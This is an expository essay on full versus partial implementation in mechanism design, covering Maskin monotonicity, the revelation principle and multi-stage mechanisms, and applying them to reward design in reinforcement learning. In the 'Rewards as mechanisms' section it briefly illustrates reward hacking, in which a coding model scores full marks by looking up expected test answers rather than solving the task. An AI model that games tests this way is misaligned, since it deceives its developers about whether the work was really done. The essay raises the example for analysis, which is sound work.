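# Full implementation from mechanism design as a standard for reward design

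## What separates one good equilibrium from only good equilibria?

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that deals with writing rules. Most economists predict what people will do in an existing institution, such as a market or a voting system. A mechanism designer instead starts from the result she wants and looks for rules under which people will bring it about, even though they pursue their own interests and know things she does not. The rules, called the mechanism, might be an auction format, an electoral procedure, or a contract between a home buyer and a builder.

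The same rules often allow several equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour where no participant can gain by changing only their own behaviour. In an auction where every winner pays the same price per unit, bidders may compete, or they may split the goods at a very low price, each bidding so aggressively for their own share that no one else would gain by trying to take it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, cites evidence that this kind of tacit collusion has plagued many real auctions, including the UK electricity market. Partial implementation requires at least one equilibrium to give a result the designer accepts, while full implementation requires every equilibrium to do so.

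AI developers face a similar choice. In reinforcement learning, a developer writes a rule for scoring behaviour, called a reward, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. Quite different behaviours may earn the same top score, and the developer does not pick which one the algorithm finds. Full implementation here would mean a reward under which the developer would accept every top-scoring behaviour.

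The economic theory grew out of a debate in the 1930s and 1940s over whether central planners could match markets. Eric Maskin recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), that the economists in this debate left terms such as "decentralization" undefined, which frustrated Leonid Hurwicz. Hurwicz supplied formal definitions in papers of 1960 and 1972, including one of incentive compatibility, which means that honesty is in each participant's own interest. Maskin then asked when a designer can make all the equilibria good. He circulated the first general answer in 1977 but did not publish it until 1999. The answer depends on a condition now called Maskin monotonicity.

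### From an example to the definitions

Maskin's lecture has a small example. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. In state 1 they care mostly about the present, and in state 2 they care a great deal about the future. Alice and Bob know the state and the authority does not. Their rankings, from best to worst, are these:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
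| Bob | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

The authority wants both consumers to get their first or second choice, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Asking them for the state doesn't work, because Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always answers "state 2", and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always answers "state 1". If the authority flips a coin when they disagree, it gets the right fuel half the time.

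The following rules do better. Alice picks a row and Bob picks a column at the same time, and the authority supplies the fuel in the cell they select.

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil | coal |
| Alice: Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, and Alice prefers Top when Bob plays Left, so they get oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob prefers Right when Alice plays Bottom, so they get gas. Each state has exactly one equilibrium, and it gives the outcome the authority wants.

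The general definitions need little more than this, and the notation here adapts that of Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*. Let θ stand for the state of the world and u_i(a, θ) for agent i's payoff from outcome a in that state. A social choice rule F lists, for each state, a non-empty set F(θ) of acceptable outcomes. A mechanism gives every agent a set of possible messages and a function h that turns each combination of messages m into an outcome h(m). The combination m is a Nash equilibrium in state θ if

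u_i(h(m), θ) ≥ u_i(h(m_i′, m_−i), θ)

for every agent i and every other message m_i′ that i could send, where m_−i stands for the messages of everyone else. Now let E(θ) be the set of all outcomes that the equilibria produce in state θ. The degrees of implementation differ in how E relates to F, and each condition must hold in every state:

- Partial implementation: E(θ) ∩ F(θ) ≠ ∅. Some equilibrium gives an acceptable outcome.
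- Full implementation: ∅ ≠ E(θ) ⊆ F(θ). An equilibrium exists, and all equilibria give acceptable outcomes.
- Exact full implementation: E(θ) = F(θ). In addition, some equilibrium reaches every acceptable outcome.
- Unique implementation: there is only one equilibrium, and its outcome is acceptable.

The exact condition matters little to a designer who would be happy with any acceptable outcome. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that a mechanism that satisfies the looser condition for a rule F also satisfies the exact condition for some narrower rule whose outcomes all come from F.

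"Weak implementation" has two meanings in this literature, and only one of them rules out bad equilibria. For Maskin and Sjostrom, and for the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, weak implementation requires every equilibrium to be good, and full implementation also requires every good outcome to be reachable. Kartik and Tercieux (2008), in *Implementation with Evidence*, use "weak" as a synonym for "partial", which requires only one good equilibrium. The lecture notes in Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) likewise call implementation "strong" if all equilibria are good and "weak" if some are.

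*Market tallies* (Vaccari, 2026) constructs a market in which a sensible mechanism passes the partial test but fails the full one. One seller has a high-quality good and the other a low-quality good, and neither seller has any costs. The high-type buyer values the two goods at 10 and 5, and the low-type buyer values them at 6 and 4. The best matching gives the better good to the high type, for a surplus of 10 + 4 = 14. A registry certifies that there is one buyer of each type without identifying which is which. The buyers then report their types, and the mechanism cancels all trade unless the reports include one of each. Otherwise, it matches buyers to goods by their reports and sets each price halfway between the seller's cost and the reported type's value for the good.

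Honesty is an equilibrium because a lone liar would make the count come out wrong and lose the trade. But if the buyers swap identities, the count still comes out right, and the same threat now deters telling the truth, since a single correction would upset the count and leave everyone with nothing. In this equilibrium, the low type gets the better good for 5 and keeps 1, the high type gets the worse good for 2 and keeps 3, and total surplus falls to 6 + 5 = 11. Both buyers are worse off than under honesty, where they would keep 2 and 5, so a bad equilibrium can persist although nobody benefits from it.

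### The revelation principle and its silence about other equilibria

Economists nevertheless build much of mechanism design on partial implementation, largely because of a theorem called the revelation principle. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and Roger Myerson and others extended it. The theorem concerns direct mechanisms, in which each agent reports his type, meaning his private information. If some mechanism has an equilibrium that achieves an outcome, then a direct mechanism can achieve the same outcome with honest reporting as an equilibrium.

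The proof simulates an equilibrium of an arbitrary mechanism, in which an agent of type t sends the message m(t). In the new mechanism, each agent reports his type, and the mechanism sends the corresponding message for him. An agent who falsely reports t′ gets what he would have got by sending m(t′) in the old mechanism, which was no better for him than sending m(t). Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and it gives the same outcome as the old equilibrium. In the example from the Brown University notes, the highest bidder wins an auction and pays twice the second-highest bid, so bidders bid half of what the item is worth to them. In the new mechanism, bidders report their values, the mechanism halves them to get the bids, and the winner pays twice the second-highest bid. This equals the second-highest reported value, so the new mechanism is the ordinary second-price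 auction.

The guarantee covers only the equilibrium chosen in the step "fix one of its equilibria". The construction copies that equilibrium into a new game, which may have others. Maskin and Sjostrom give an extreme case. Three or more agents all know the state, and a planner asks each to announce it, ignoring a single dissenter. Because no one person can change the result, any unanimous announcement is an equilibrium, whether it is true or false.

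Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that this gap is inherent in the revelation principle. Suppose a designer values each mechanism by applying a continuous rule to the set of payoffs she could get in its equilibria, and the resulting value always lies between the worst and best of those payoffs. She can restrict herself to honest direct mechanisms without loss in every environment only if her rule is to take the best payoff. Whitmeyer calls the revelation principle a "principle of optimism".

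His proof uses a game in which two agents each have a private type, 0 or 1, and each reports a 0 or a 1. Each receives 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Both telling the truth and both lying are therefore equilibria, and the designer does worse when both lie. She can remove the bad equilibrium by adding a third message that gives agents a higher payoff than any false report but, once false reports are ruled out, a lower payoff than the truth. A direct mechanism can't include that message because it allows only as many reports as there are types. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, finds the same for a designer who recommends actions instead of collecting reports, in games where the agents are unsure of the state. Recommendations alone can fail to give agents information that would make obedience the only equilibrium.

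A designer can use payments to eliminate bad equilibria. Whitmeyer shows that when agents' types are independent, each agent cares only about his own type, payoffs are additive in money and payments can be unlimited, some direct mechanism has honesty as its only equilibrium and gives the designer a payoff as close as she likes to the original one. The designer changes the payments so that, for each report, the changes average to zero when the other agents are honest, but eliminate every other equilibrium.

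*Mechanism Design for Fair Allocation* (2015) describes the usual practice in work on agents with private information, which is to show that truth-telling is an equilibrium and leave the other equilibria unexamined. The standard defence is that truth is a focal point, an option that stands out so plainly that each agent expects the others to choose it. This defence assumes that an agent will be sincere whenever sincerity is an equilibrium strategy, a premise that *Reasoning about Social Choice Functions* (2011) states explicitly.

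This has some merit. To tell a shared lie, agents must settle on the same one, often out of many, but they can tell the truth without coordinating. The buyers in Vaccari's market would have to coordinate on a swap that costs both of them money. Where honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for an agent whatever the others do, the agent doesn't need to guess their behaviour. Maskin and Sjostrom therefore consider multiple equilibria much less worrying in that case.

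The defence that agents will be drawn to the honest equilibrium is weaker in other settings. It doesn't apply to mechanisms in which honesty is not an equilibrium. In a double auction, a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade if the buyer's is higher, and the buyer has reason to bid low and the seller to ask high. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 1989 result that this auction has uncountably many equilibria, with welfare ranging from the best attainable down to zero. Agents may also prefer the bad equilibrium, as colluding bidders do. Whether honesty attracts people also depends on how they interpret their options. Maskin and Sjostrom note that in experiments, even changing the labels on the strategies changes behaviour.

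### Paying one forecaster

A single agent doesn't have to guess what others will do, so an equilibrium is just an optimal choice. Partial and full implementation still differ. Suppose an event has probability 0.7, a forecaster knows this, and a client pays him based on the probability p he reports and whether the event occurs. The client wants him to report p = 0.7.

She might try a linear score, which pays p if the event occurs and 1 − p if it does not. The forecaster expects 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. He expects 0.58 if he reports his true belief of 0.7 but 0.70 if he reports certainty, so the linear score does not achieve even partial implementation.

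A constant payment, say 0.5 whatever he reports, makes honesty optimal along with every other report. This is partial implementation in its emptiest form.

The Brier score, written as a reward, is 1 minus the squared error, where the error is the gap between p and the result (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). The expected score is

1 − 0.7(1 − p)² − 0.3p² = 0.79 − (p − 0.7)².

When the true probability is 0.7, the forecaster's expected score is highest only at p = 0.7. The expected score is 0.79 for that honest report, 0.75 for a report of 0.5 and 0.70 for a report of 1. Honest reporting is uniquely optimal for any true probability q, because reporting p instead of q lowers the expected score by exactly (p − q)².

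Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if the honest report maximises the expected score for every possible q, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the constant score is only proper. When the client accepts only the honest number, a proper score gives partial implementation and a strictly proper one gives unique implementation.

Whether a score achieves full implementation depends on what the client will accept. For example, a score might pay 1 when the forecast falls on the correct side of one half and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 then expects to earn 0.7 from any report above 0.5, so 0.51 and 0.99 do as well as the honest 0.7. This is only partial implementation if the client needs the probability itself, but it is full implementation if she only needs to know which result is more likely, since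 every optimal report indicates that correctly.

### Rewards as mechanisms

In reinforcement learning, the report is replaced by a policy π, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The learner receives a reward after each action, and the return J(π) is the policy's average total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. These terms correspond to those of mechanism design as follows.

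| Mechanism design | Reward design |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Reward function and training environment |
| Strategy | Policy |
| Equilibrium, with one agent | Policy with the highest return |
| Social choice rule | Specification: which policies are acceptable |
| State of the world | Facts the designer lacks when she writes the reward |

An acceptable policy is one whose behaviour the designer would approve if she could see all of it. Partial implementation requires at least one policy with the highest return to be acceptable, and full implementation requires all of them to be. The danger comes from reward-equivalent policies, which earn the same return in training but behave differently elsewhere or in ways the reward does not record. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point for each test its program passes. One policy writes a general solution, and another writes a program that looks up the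 expected answers to those tests. Both get full marks, so the reward does not separate them, just as the constant score does not separate 0.7 from 0.2.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, compares the vocabularies of game theory and reinforcement learning, and suggests checking any proposed match between them by setting the number of agents to one. The match between equilibrium and optimal policy passes this test, because a single agent's policy is optimal if no change of policy raises the return. He distinguishes such identities from structural analogies, in which two models share a form but the solutions of one need not be solutions of the other. The further step from the optimal policy to the policy that training produces is a structural analogy.

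Training usually improves a network through many small adjustments, so it may stop at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the return even though a very different policy would earn more. It may also stop just short of the highest return. A forecaster trained on the Brier score who settles at 0.69 loses only 0.0001 in expected score. Full implementation constrains only the policies with the highest return.

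The trained network also need not be an optimiser. An economist's agent has preferences and chooses a strategy to serve them. In training, the learning algorithm searches for a policy, and the network is the result. The network may have earned a high return without representing that return or pursuing it in new situations. The focal-point defence doesn't obviously apply here either, since a reward function doesn't label one of several tied policies as honest. Which policy training produces depends on the algorithm, the network and the data.

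## When can rules be written that leave no bad equilibrium?

Maskin's answer applies when, as in the energy example, the agents all know the state of the world and the designer does not. Economists call this complete information. It is a strong assumption because each agent must know everyone else's preferences as well as his own.

### Maskin monotonicity

The answer turns on what happens to an outcome's place in each agent's ranking when the state changes. For agent i, let L_i(a, θ) be the set of outcomes that i considers no better than a in state θ:

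L_i(a, θ) = {b : u_i(b, θ) ≤ u_i(a, θ)}.

A social choice rule F is monotonic if the following holds for every outcome a and every pair of states θ and θ′:

if a ∈ F(θ), and L_i(a, θ) ⊆ L_i(a, θ′) for every agent i, then a ∈ F(θ′).

The inclusion means that whatever i ranked no higher than a in the old state still ranks no higher than a in the new one. If this holds for every agent, a must stay acceptable. The designer is free to drop a if even one alternative has moved above it in one agent's ranking.

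Maskin's first theorem is that a designer can exactly implement a rule in Nash equilibrium only if the rule is monotonic. Suppose a mechanism exactly implements F, and a is acceptable in θ. Then some combination of messages m is an equilibrium in θ and yields a. Since m is an equilibrium, every outcome agent i could get by changing only his own message lies in L_i(a, θ). If a falls in nobody's ranking when the state changes from θ to θ′, those outcomes also lie in L_i(a, θ′), so no agent can gain by changing his message in θ′ either. So m is also an equilibrium in θ′, where it still yields a. Since the mechanism exactly implements F, every equilibrium outcome is acceptable, so a must be acceptable in θ′.

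The proof assumes nothing about the mechanism except that agents play a Nash equilibrium, so the result holds however the messages are designed. Multi-stage and approximate mechanisms avoid it only by changing the definition of equilibrium or of success.

The energy authority's rule, which selects oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, passes the test. When state 1 changes to state 2, oil falls below nuclear power in Alice's ranking. If she and Bob were still playing Top and Left in the authority's two-by-two table, they would get oil, but she could switch to Bottom and get nuclear power. When state 2 changes to state 1, gas falls below nuclear power in Bob's ranking. If they were still playing Bottom and Right, they would get gas, but he could switch to Left and get nuclear power.

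Maskin then alters the example so that the rule fails. Both consumers keep their state 1 rankings in state 2, except that Alice swaps coal and nuclear power, her two least favourite fuels. The authority now wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. Oil doesn't fall in either consumer's ranking. In both states, gas is the only fuel Alice prefers to oil, so any move away from oil that benefits her in state 2 would also benefit her in state 1. Any equilibrium that gives oil in state 1 is therefore also an equilibrium in state 2, where the authority wants nuclear power.

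### Solomon and the two mothers

In the biblical story, two women claim the same child and King Solomon has to decide between them. Call them Anne and Bess. They both know who the mother is, and Solomon does not. He can give the child to Anne (outcome a), to Bess (b) or to neither (c), which in the story means cutting the child in two. The mother would rather see the other woman keep the child than have it killed, while the impostor would rather that neither had it. These are their rankings, from best to worst:

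| | Anne is the mother | Bess is the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Anne | a, b, c | a, c, b |
| Bess | b, c, a | b, a, c |

The just rule selects a when Anne is the mother and b when Bess is. Anne ranks a first in both cases. Bess ranks a last if she is the impostor and second if she is the mother. So when the mother changes from Anne to Bess, a falls in neither woman's ranking, and monotonicity would require the rule to still accept a. The rule accepts only b, so no mechanism with these three outcomes fully implements it.

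Suppose that under some set of rules Anne gets the child in equilibrium when she is the mother. Bess ranks that outcome last, so she would send any message that changed it. Since this is an equilibrium, she must have no such message. She can't change the outcome when she is the mother either, and Anne has no reason to, because she is getting her favourite outcome. The same messages are therefore still an equilibrium, and Anne gets the child even though Bess is the mother. The biblical Solomon gave the child to the woman who offered to give it up, but an impostor who had understood the rule would have made the same offer.

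With only the two women, Solomon can't achieve partial implementation either. By the argument just given, Anne would need a message that wins her the child whatever Bess sends, and Bess would need one that wins her the child whatever Anne sends, but two such messages can't both exist. If a neighbour also knows the truth and doesn't care who gets the child, Solomon can ask all three and follow the majority, which makes honesty an equilibrium. As in the planner's poll described earlier, a unanimous lie is an equilibrium too. Better rules would not help here, because the neighbour's ranking is the same in both states and so the rule for awarding the child is still not monotonic.

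### The canonical mechanism

Monotonicity alone does not guarantee that a designer can implement a rule. The standard second condition is no veto power, which means that an outcome is acceptable under the rule whenever all agents, or all but one, rank it first. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1999) shows that with three or more agents, a designer can exactly implement any rule that satisfies both conditions. The paper's 1977 version lacked a complete proof, which other economists supplied in the 1980s.

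The proof constructs a single mechanism, known as the canonical mechanism, that works for every such rule and in which each agent announces an outcome, a state and an integer.

1. If all agents announce the same outcome a and state θ, and a is acceptable in θ, they get a.
2. If all but one agent announce such a pair, the dissenter j gets the outcome he announced, provided it belongs to L_j(a, θ). Otherwise they get a.
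3. In every other case, the agent with the highest integer gets the outcome he announced.

The original energy example illustrates this if it includes a third consumer, Carol, who ranks coal first, then oil, gas and nuclear power, in both states. In each state, the three consumers have three different favourites, so the no-veto-power condition holds automatically.

Suppose it is state 2 and all three announce "gas, state 2". A dissenter can get only a fuel that he or she likes no better than gas, so the honest announcement is an equilibrium. Now suppose all three announce "oil, state 1" when it is state 2. Alice can dissent and ask for nuclear power. The second rule grants it because she likes nuclear power less than oil in state 1, the state the others announced. Nuclear power is her favourite in state 2, so she gains by dissenting and the lie is not an equilibrium. The rule gives a dissenter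 only outcomes she would like no better than the agreed one if the others were telling the truth, so it can reward someone for exposing a lie without tempting anyone to spoil an honest consensus. Monotonicity guarantees that for every shared announcement that leads to an unacceptable outcome, someone can gain by dissenting as Alice does.

In the remaining cases, the agents disagree. Any agent other than a lone dissenter can then change his report, name the highest integer and take his favourite outcome. In an equilibrium, all of these agents must therefore already be getting their favourite, so the outcome is acceptable by no veto power. Alice, Bob and Carol have different favourites, so disagreement among them is never an equilibrium.

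The mechanism needs three agents because, when two agents contradict each other, the designer can't tell which one is the dissenter. Maskin and Sjostrom describe an extra condition for two agents, which requires an outcome bad enough to deter each from sending the message that belongs to the other state. This condition holds automatically in most economic settings, but not in Solomon's case.

The no-veto-power condition, by contrast, is stronger than necessary. If a designer accepts every outcome that all agents like at least as well as some fixed status quo, each agent has a veto, yet she can still implement the rule when there are three or more agents. Vladimir Danilov found a stronger form of monotonicity that, according to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), is both necessary and sufficient for three or more agents. Maskin and Sjostrom note, however, that his condition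 is sufficient in general but necessary only when the range of possible preferences is wide enough.

A designer who does not need every acceptable outcome to be reachable can start from a rule that is not monotonic and remove some of its outcomes. She removes outcome a from the list for state θ if a is unacceptable in some other state even though it has not fallen in anyone's ranking there. If this leaves any state with no outcomes, full implementation is impossible even in this looser sense. If every state keeps at least one outcome, three agents and no veto power are again enough.

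### The trouble with integer games

The proof's third rule has drawn persistent criticism because it eliminates bad equilibria by sending agents into a contest that has no solution. The agent who names the highest integer wins, so 8 loses to 9, and 9 loses to 10. An agent whose opponent might name any integer has no best reply, since a higher number always wins more often. The theory excludes this contest as an outcome only because it provides no prediction of what agents would do there.

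Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, calls such devices "tail-chasing" and shows how much of a designer's apparent power depends on them. He assumes only that agents avoid dominated strategies, meaning those for which another strategy is never worse and sometimes better. If the designer may use any mechanism, she can implement every social choice rule under a basic condition on preferences. Once Jackson excludes tail-chasing, she can implement a rule that picks one outcome per state only if it makes honesty a dominant strategy, which few interesting rules do.

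Designers can replace the integer game with a finite version, the modulo game. Each of n agents names a number from 1 to n, and the remainder when the sum is divided by n determines the winner. Given the others' numbers, any agent can choose a number that makes him win, so if the agents want different outcomes, there is still no equilibrium in which each picks a definite number. But every finite game has an equilibrium if agents may randomise, as people do in rock-paper-scissors, and these mixed equilibria, which many proofs don't cover, may give bad outcomes.

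A mechanism with no bad pure equilibrium can still have a bad mixed one. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, recount an example of Jackson's with two agents and four outcomes, a, b, c and d. The rule is monotonic and selects a in one state and c in the other. Any finite mechanism that implements it for agents who don't randomise also has a mixed equilibrium in the second state that sometimes gives a or b. In that state, one agent likes a best, the other likes b best, and both rank c and d last, so they can compete for a and b without either being tempted to settle for c or d. The example is somewhat artificial, since the designer is trying to impose c when both agents consider it the worst outcome available.

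Chen and colleagues show that a designer who can use lotteries and fines doesn't need integer games. Under their assumptions, she can use a finite mechanism to implement a single-valued rule, one that picks a single outcome in each state, if and only if the rule is monotonic. Their result covers mixed equilibria, holds with two agents and doesn't require the no-veto-power condition.

In their mechanism, each agent reports his own preferences and separately lists everyone's. The designer draws two agents at random and compares their lists. If the lists match and the second agent's report of his own preferences gives him no cause to object, she implements the outcome that the rule prescribes for the listed preferences. Otherwise, she usually implements the outcome that the second agent's report of his own preferences calls for, but with a small probability she runs a lottery that makes reporting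 one's own preferences honestly strictly better than any lie. She also fines agents whose lists disagree.

Suppose there were an equilibrium in which objections or conflicts sometimes occurred. The lottery would then matter, so the agents it affects would report their own preferences honestly, and the fines would make the others list those preferences correctly. All the lists would then be accurate and nobody would have reason to object, which contradicts the assumption. So in every equilibrium the lists agree, no one objects or pays a fine, and monotonicity ensures that the outcome is right. With three or more agents, the threatened fines can be as small as the designer likes, provided that the rule would be monotonic without money.

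The result requires complete information, although it still holds when agents are slightly unsure of the state. It also assumes a finite number of states, a designer who can randomise and impose fines, and agents who value money in the same way whatever the outcome. Where these assumptions hold, the objection to integer games no longer counts against Maskin's theorem. Jackson's example shows that the theorem for finite mechanisms can fail without these assumptions.

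### How much monotonicity rules out

When agents might have any preferences, monotonicity excludes most of the single-valued rules that anyone would want. If ties are possible, only constant rules are monotonic. Suppose a monotonic rule chose a in one state and b in another. Take a third state, where everyone ranks a and b equal first. Nobody ranks a lower than in the first state or b lower than in the second, so the rule would have to choose both, but a single-valued rule can choose only one.

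Excluding ties from agents' rankings helps little. Suppose agents can have any strict ranking of the outcomes, and the rule can select at least three of those outcomes. A monotonic rule is then strategy-proof, which means that when each agent is asked to report his ranking, reporting it truthfully is a dominant strategy. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that such a rule must be dictatorial, so that one particular agent always gets his favourite among the outcomes the rule can select.

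Familiar voting methods fail too. Under plurality rule, the candidate with the most first places wins. If three of seven voters rank a first, two rank b first, and the last two rank c first, b second and a third, then a wins by 3 to 2 to 2. If the last two voters then move b above c, b wins by 4 to 3, although a has fallen in nobody's ranking. Maskin and Sjostrom report that with three or more candidates, no mechanism implements plurality rule or Borda's method of awarding points by rank in Nash equilibrium, even in the looser sense.

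Full implementation is especially hard with two people. If they may rank the outcomes in any strict order, and a rule never picks an outcome when both prefer another, then the rule can be Nash-implemented only if it is dictatorial. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) gives an example in which a compromise rule for two people violates monotonicity. It also cites Hannu Vartiainen's proof that no mechanism Nash-implements a bargaining solution that treats the two sides alike and leaves no mutual gains unused.

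A monotonic rule must also accept the same outcomes in two states if everyone ranks the available options the same way in both. This is a problem for a designer who wants to maximise total welfare. She may need to change the outcome because one person now cares twice as much, but she can't if no ranking has changed.

These results are much less restrictive when the designer accepts several outcomes or knows more about preferences. With three or more agents, she can always implement the rule that rejects an outcome only if all agents prefer the same alternative to it. This rule is permissive, since it accepts any outcome that even one agent ranks first. She can also implement majority rule between two options, given an odd number of voters and no ties. In trade, monotonicity is often a very weak restriction. If a buyer comes to value a good more, the quantity he was buying falls in his ranking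 against a slightly larger quantity at a slightly higher total price. Almost any change in what the parties want produces a fall of this kind. The theorem therefore restricts designers of general voting systems much more than designers of markets.

Even a good strategy-proof rule can have bad equilibria, so strategy-proofness does not guarantee full implementation. Suppose three flatmates each report their ideal temperature and set the thermostat to the middle report. If each prefers temperatures closer to his ideal, none can do better than to report honestly. But if all three report 30 degrees, no one can change the middle report alone, so this is an equilibrium even if they would all like 20. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* makes the same point about median rules generally, and notes that removing such equilibria while keeping honesty dominant is substantially harder than either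 task alone.

### What the designer can act on

Chen and colleagues call the agent who can upset a false consensus a "whistle-blower", and the alternative that tempts him a "test allocation". The necessity proof shows that a designer needs both to remove a bad equilibrium left over from another state. Some agent must rank an alternative above the outcome in the true state but not in that other state, and the designer must be able to offer him that alternative. A reward designer meets a similar limit when no reward available to her can separate a good policy from a bad one.

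Solomon lacks a test allocation because his list of outcomes is too short. Suppose he can also demand money, and that Bess would pay up to 100 to get the child instead of Anne if Bess is the mother, but only up to 40 if she is not. Consider the outcome "Bess gets the child and pays 70". Bess prefers this to Anne getting the child if Bess is the mother, but not if she is an impostor, so Solomon can use it as a test allocation. If the same holds for Anne, the just rule becomes monotonic, and under the assumptions of Chen and colleagues a finite mechanism implements it without either woman paying anything in equilibrium. Solomon needs to know enough about the two amounts to set a price between them.

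Evidence can serve the same purpose when agents rank outcomes the same way in every state. Kartik and Tercieux let agents submit documents or other signals that are easier to produce in some states than in others, and find that designers can then implement rules that are not monotonic. If agents slightly prefer honesty, any single-valued rule satisfies Kartik and Tercieux's weaker version of monotonicity, which is sufficient for implementation in economic settings. This preference gives an agent an extra reason to abandon a report when it is false.

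The designer may also be unable to use a difference in rankings that does exist. Gavan and Penta, in *Safe Implementation*, describe a competition authority that can leave three national monopolies alone, open their markets to competition, or let the indebted third firm go bankrupt and divide its market between the other two. The authority wants to keep the monopolies when demand in the third firm's market is low and introduce competition when it is medium or high. When demand is high, all three firms prefer monopoly to competition, so the authority can break up their collusion only by offering the bankruptcy option to a firm that speaks up. But a firm could then bring about the bankruptcy when demand is low, by mistake or otherwise, and the authority may be politically unable to allow it. If the authority requires that no single deviation lead to an outcome it would refuse to carry out,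 it must also accept monopoly when demand is high.

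## Can multi-stage or approximate mechanisms do more?

A designer whose rule is not monotonic can get around Maskin's necessity proof in two ways. She can make the agents move in stages and assume that they look ahead, or she can accept a small chance of the wrong outcome. In theory, either approach lets her implement almost any rule, but both depend on the agents reasoning in particular ways about one another.

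### Report, challenge and test

Moore and Repullo developed the multi-stage approach in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (1988). Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate it in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (2012) with a buyer and a seller of a single item. The item is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both can see the quality but a court cannot, so they can't simply write a contract that depends on it. They want the buyer to pay exactly what the item is worth.

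This rule is not monotonic. When the quality rises from low to high, the outcome "trade at 10" falls in nobody's ranking, since the seller cares only about money and the buyer now likes the item more. With only one item, the designer can't tempt him with a larger quantity at a higher price. The staged mechanism works as follows:

1. The buyer reports high or low quality. If he reports high, he pays 14 and the game ends.
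2. If he reports low, the seller can accept the report, in which case he pays 10 and the game ends, or she can challenge it.
3. If she challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and is offered the item for 6. If he accepts, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If he rejects the offer, she pays a fine of 9 herself, and a coin flip decides who gets the item.

To solve the game, start at the end. The buyer has lost his fine whatever he does at stage 3, so he compares only what he can still gain:

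| | Accept the item for 6 | Reject and flip the coin |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 14 − 6 = 8 | 14 / 2 = 7 |
| Low quality | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 / 2 = 5 |

Suppose the quality is high and the buyer reports low. The seller knows the buyer would accept the offer, so she challenges and collects 15 instead of 10. The buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, whereas an honest report would have left him with 0. If the quality is low, he would reject the offer. A challenge would then cost the seller 9 in return for a 50% chance of an item worth 10, so she accepts the report.

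The test relies on the buyer's choice between a cheap item and a coin flip, neither of which is the outcome the designer wants. When only the ranking of two such outcomes changes, a one-stage mechanism can't use the change, but in a multi-stage mechanism the designer can threaten to make the agents choose between them, which would reveal it.

The game still has a bad Nash equilibrium. When the quality is high, the buyer can report low and plan to reject any offer, so the seller does best not to challenge. The buyer loses nothing by planning this because no offer comes. Moore and Repullo exclude this equilibrium by requiring subgame perfection, which means each agent's plan must be a best reply from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The buyer would gain by accepting an offer if one came, so his threat to reject it is not credible.

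Moore and Repullo show that a designer can implement any single-valued rule in this way with at most three stages if there are three or more agents and money or another divisible private good. Two agents are enough in some cases, if the mechanism can waste enough of the good. Moore and Repullo concede that the general mechanisms are "far from simple", because several agents may have to move at once within a stage.

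### How a slight doubt undoes the test

The argument assumes that the quality is common knowledge, meaning that both parties know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Aghion and colleagues instead assume that each party gets a signal of the quality that is almost always right. Suppose high and low quality are equally likely, the seller's signal is wrong about once in 100 times, and the buyer's is wrong once in 10,000.

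Suppose the buyer always reported his signal honestly. A seller who saw a high signal and heard "low" would conclude that the buyer had seen a low signal. In the signal structure that Aghion and colleagues use, she would put the probability of low quality at about 99.5%, because his signal is much more reliable than hers, so she wouldn't challenge his report. But then a buyer with a high signal could report low and get an item worth about 14 for 10, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium. Nor does any equilibrium in mixed strategies approach the original one as the doubt shrinks.

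The bad equilibrium returns under a different pattern of errors, in which the low signal is almost certainly correct whenever the two signals conflict. In this equilibrium, the buyer always reports low and the seller never challenges. If she did challenge, a buyer who had been 99.5% sure of high quality could conclude that she had seen a low signal, which would make him more than 99% sure of *low* quality. He would then reject the offer, which is the threat that was not credible before. A buyer who knew the quality for certain could not change his mind in this way.

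Unlike the first failure, this second one depends on the buyer holding an odd belief about why the seller challenged. The seller can profit from challenging only if she expects the buyer to accept, so a buyer who considered her motive would take the challenge as a sign of high quality. But the equilibrium concept allows him to treat it as a mistake by a seller who saw a low signal.

Aghion and colleagues prove that this problem affects every finite multi-stage mechanism that implements a non-monotonic rule when the state is common knowledge. Some arbitrarily small doubt about the state gives the mechanism an equilibrium with a bad outcome, even though every agent's plan is optimal at every stage given his beliefs. By Maskin's argument, the good equilibrium from one state is still a Nash equilibrium in another state, where its outcome is wrong. Adding stages removes this unwanted equilibrium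 only by making some threat that supports it incredible, and a suitable doubt makes the threat credible again. The theorem shows only that some small doubts are harmful, so a designer who knew the pattern of errors might still find a mechanism that works. Without that knowledge, she can't rely on stages to implement more rules than Maskin's theorem allows.

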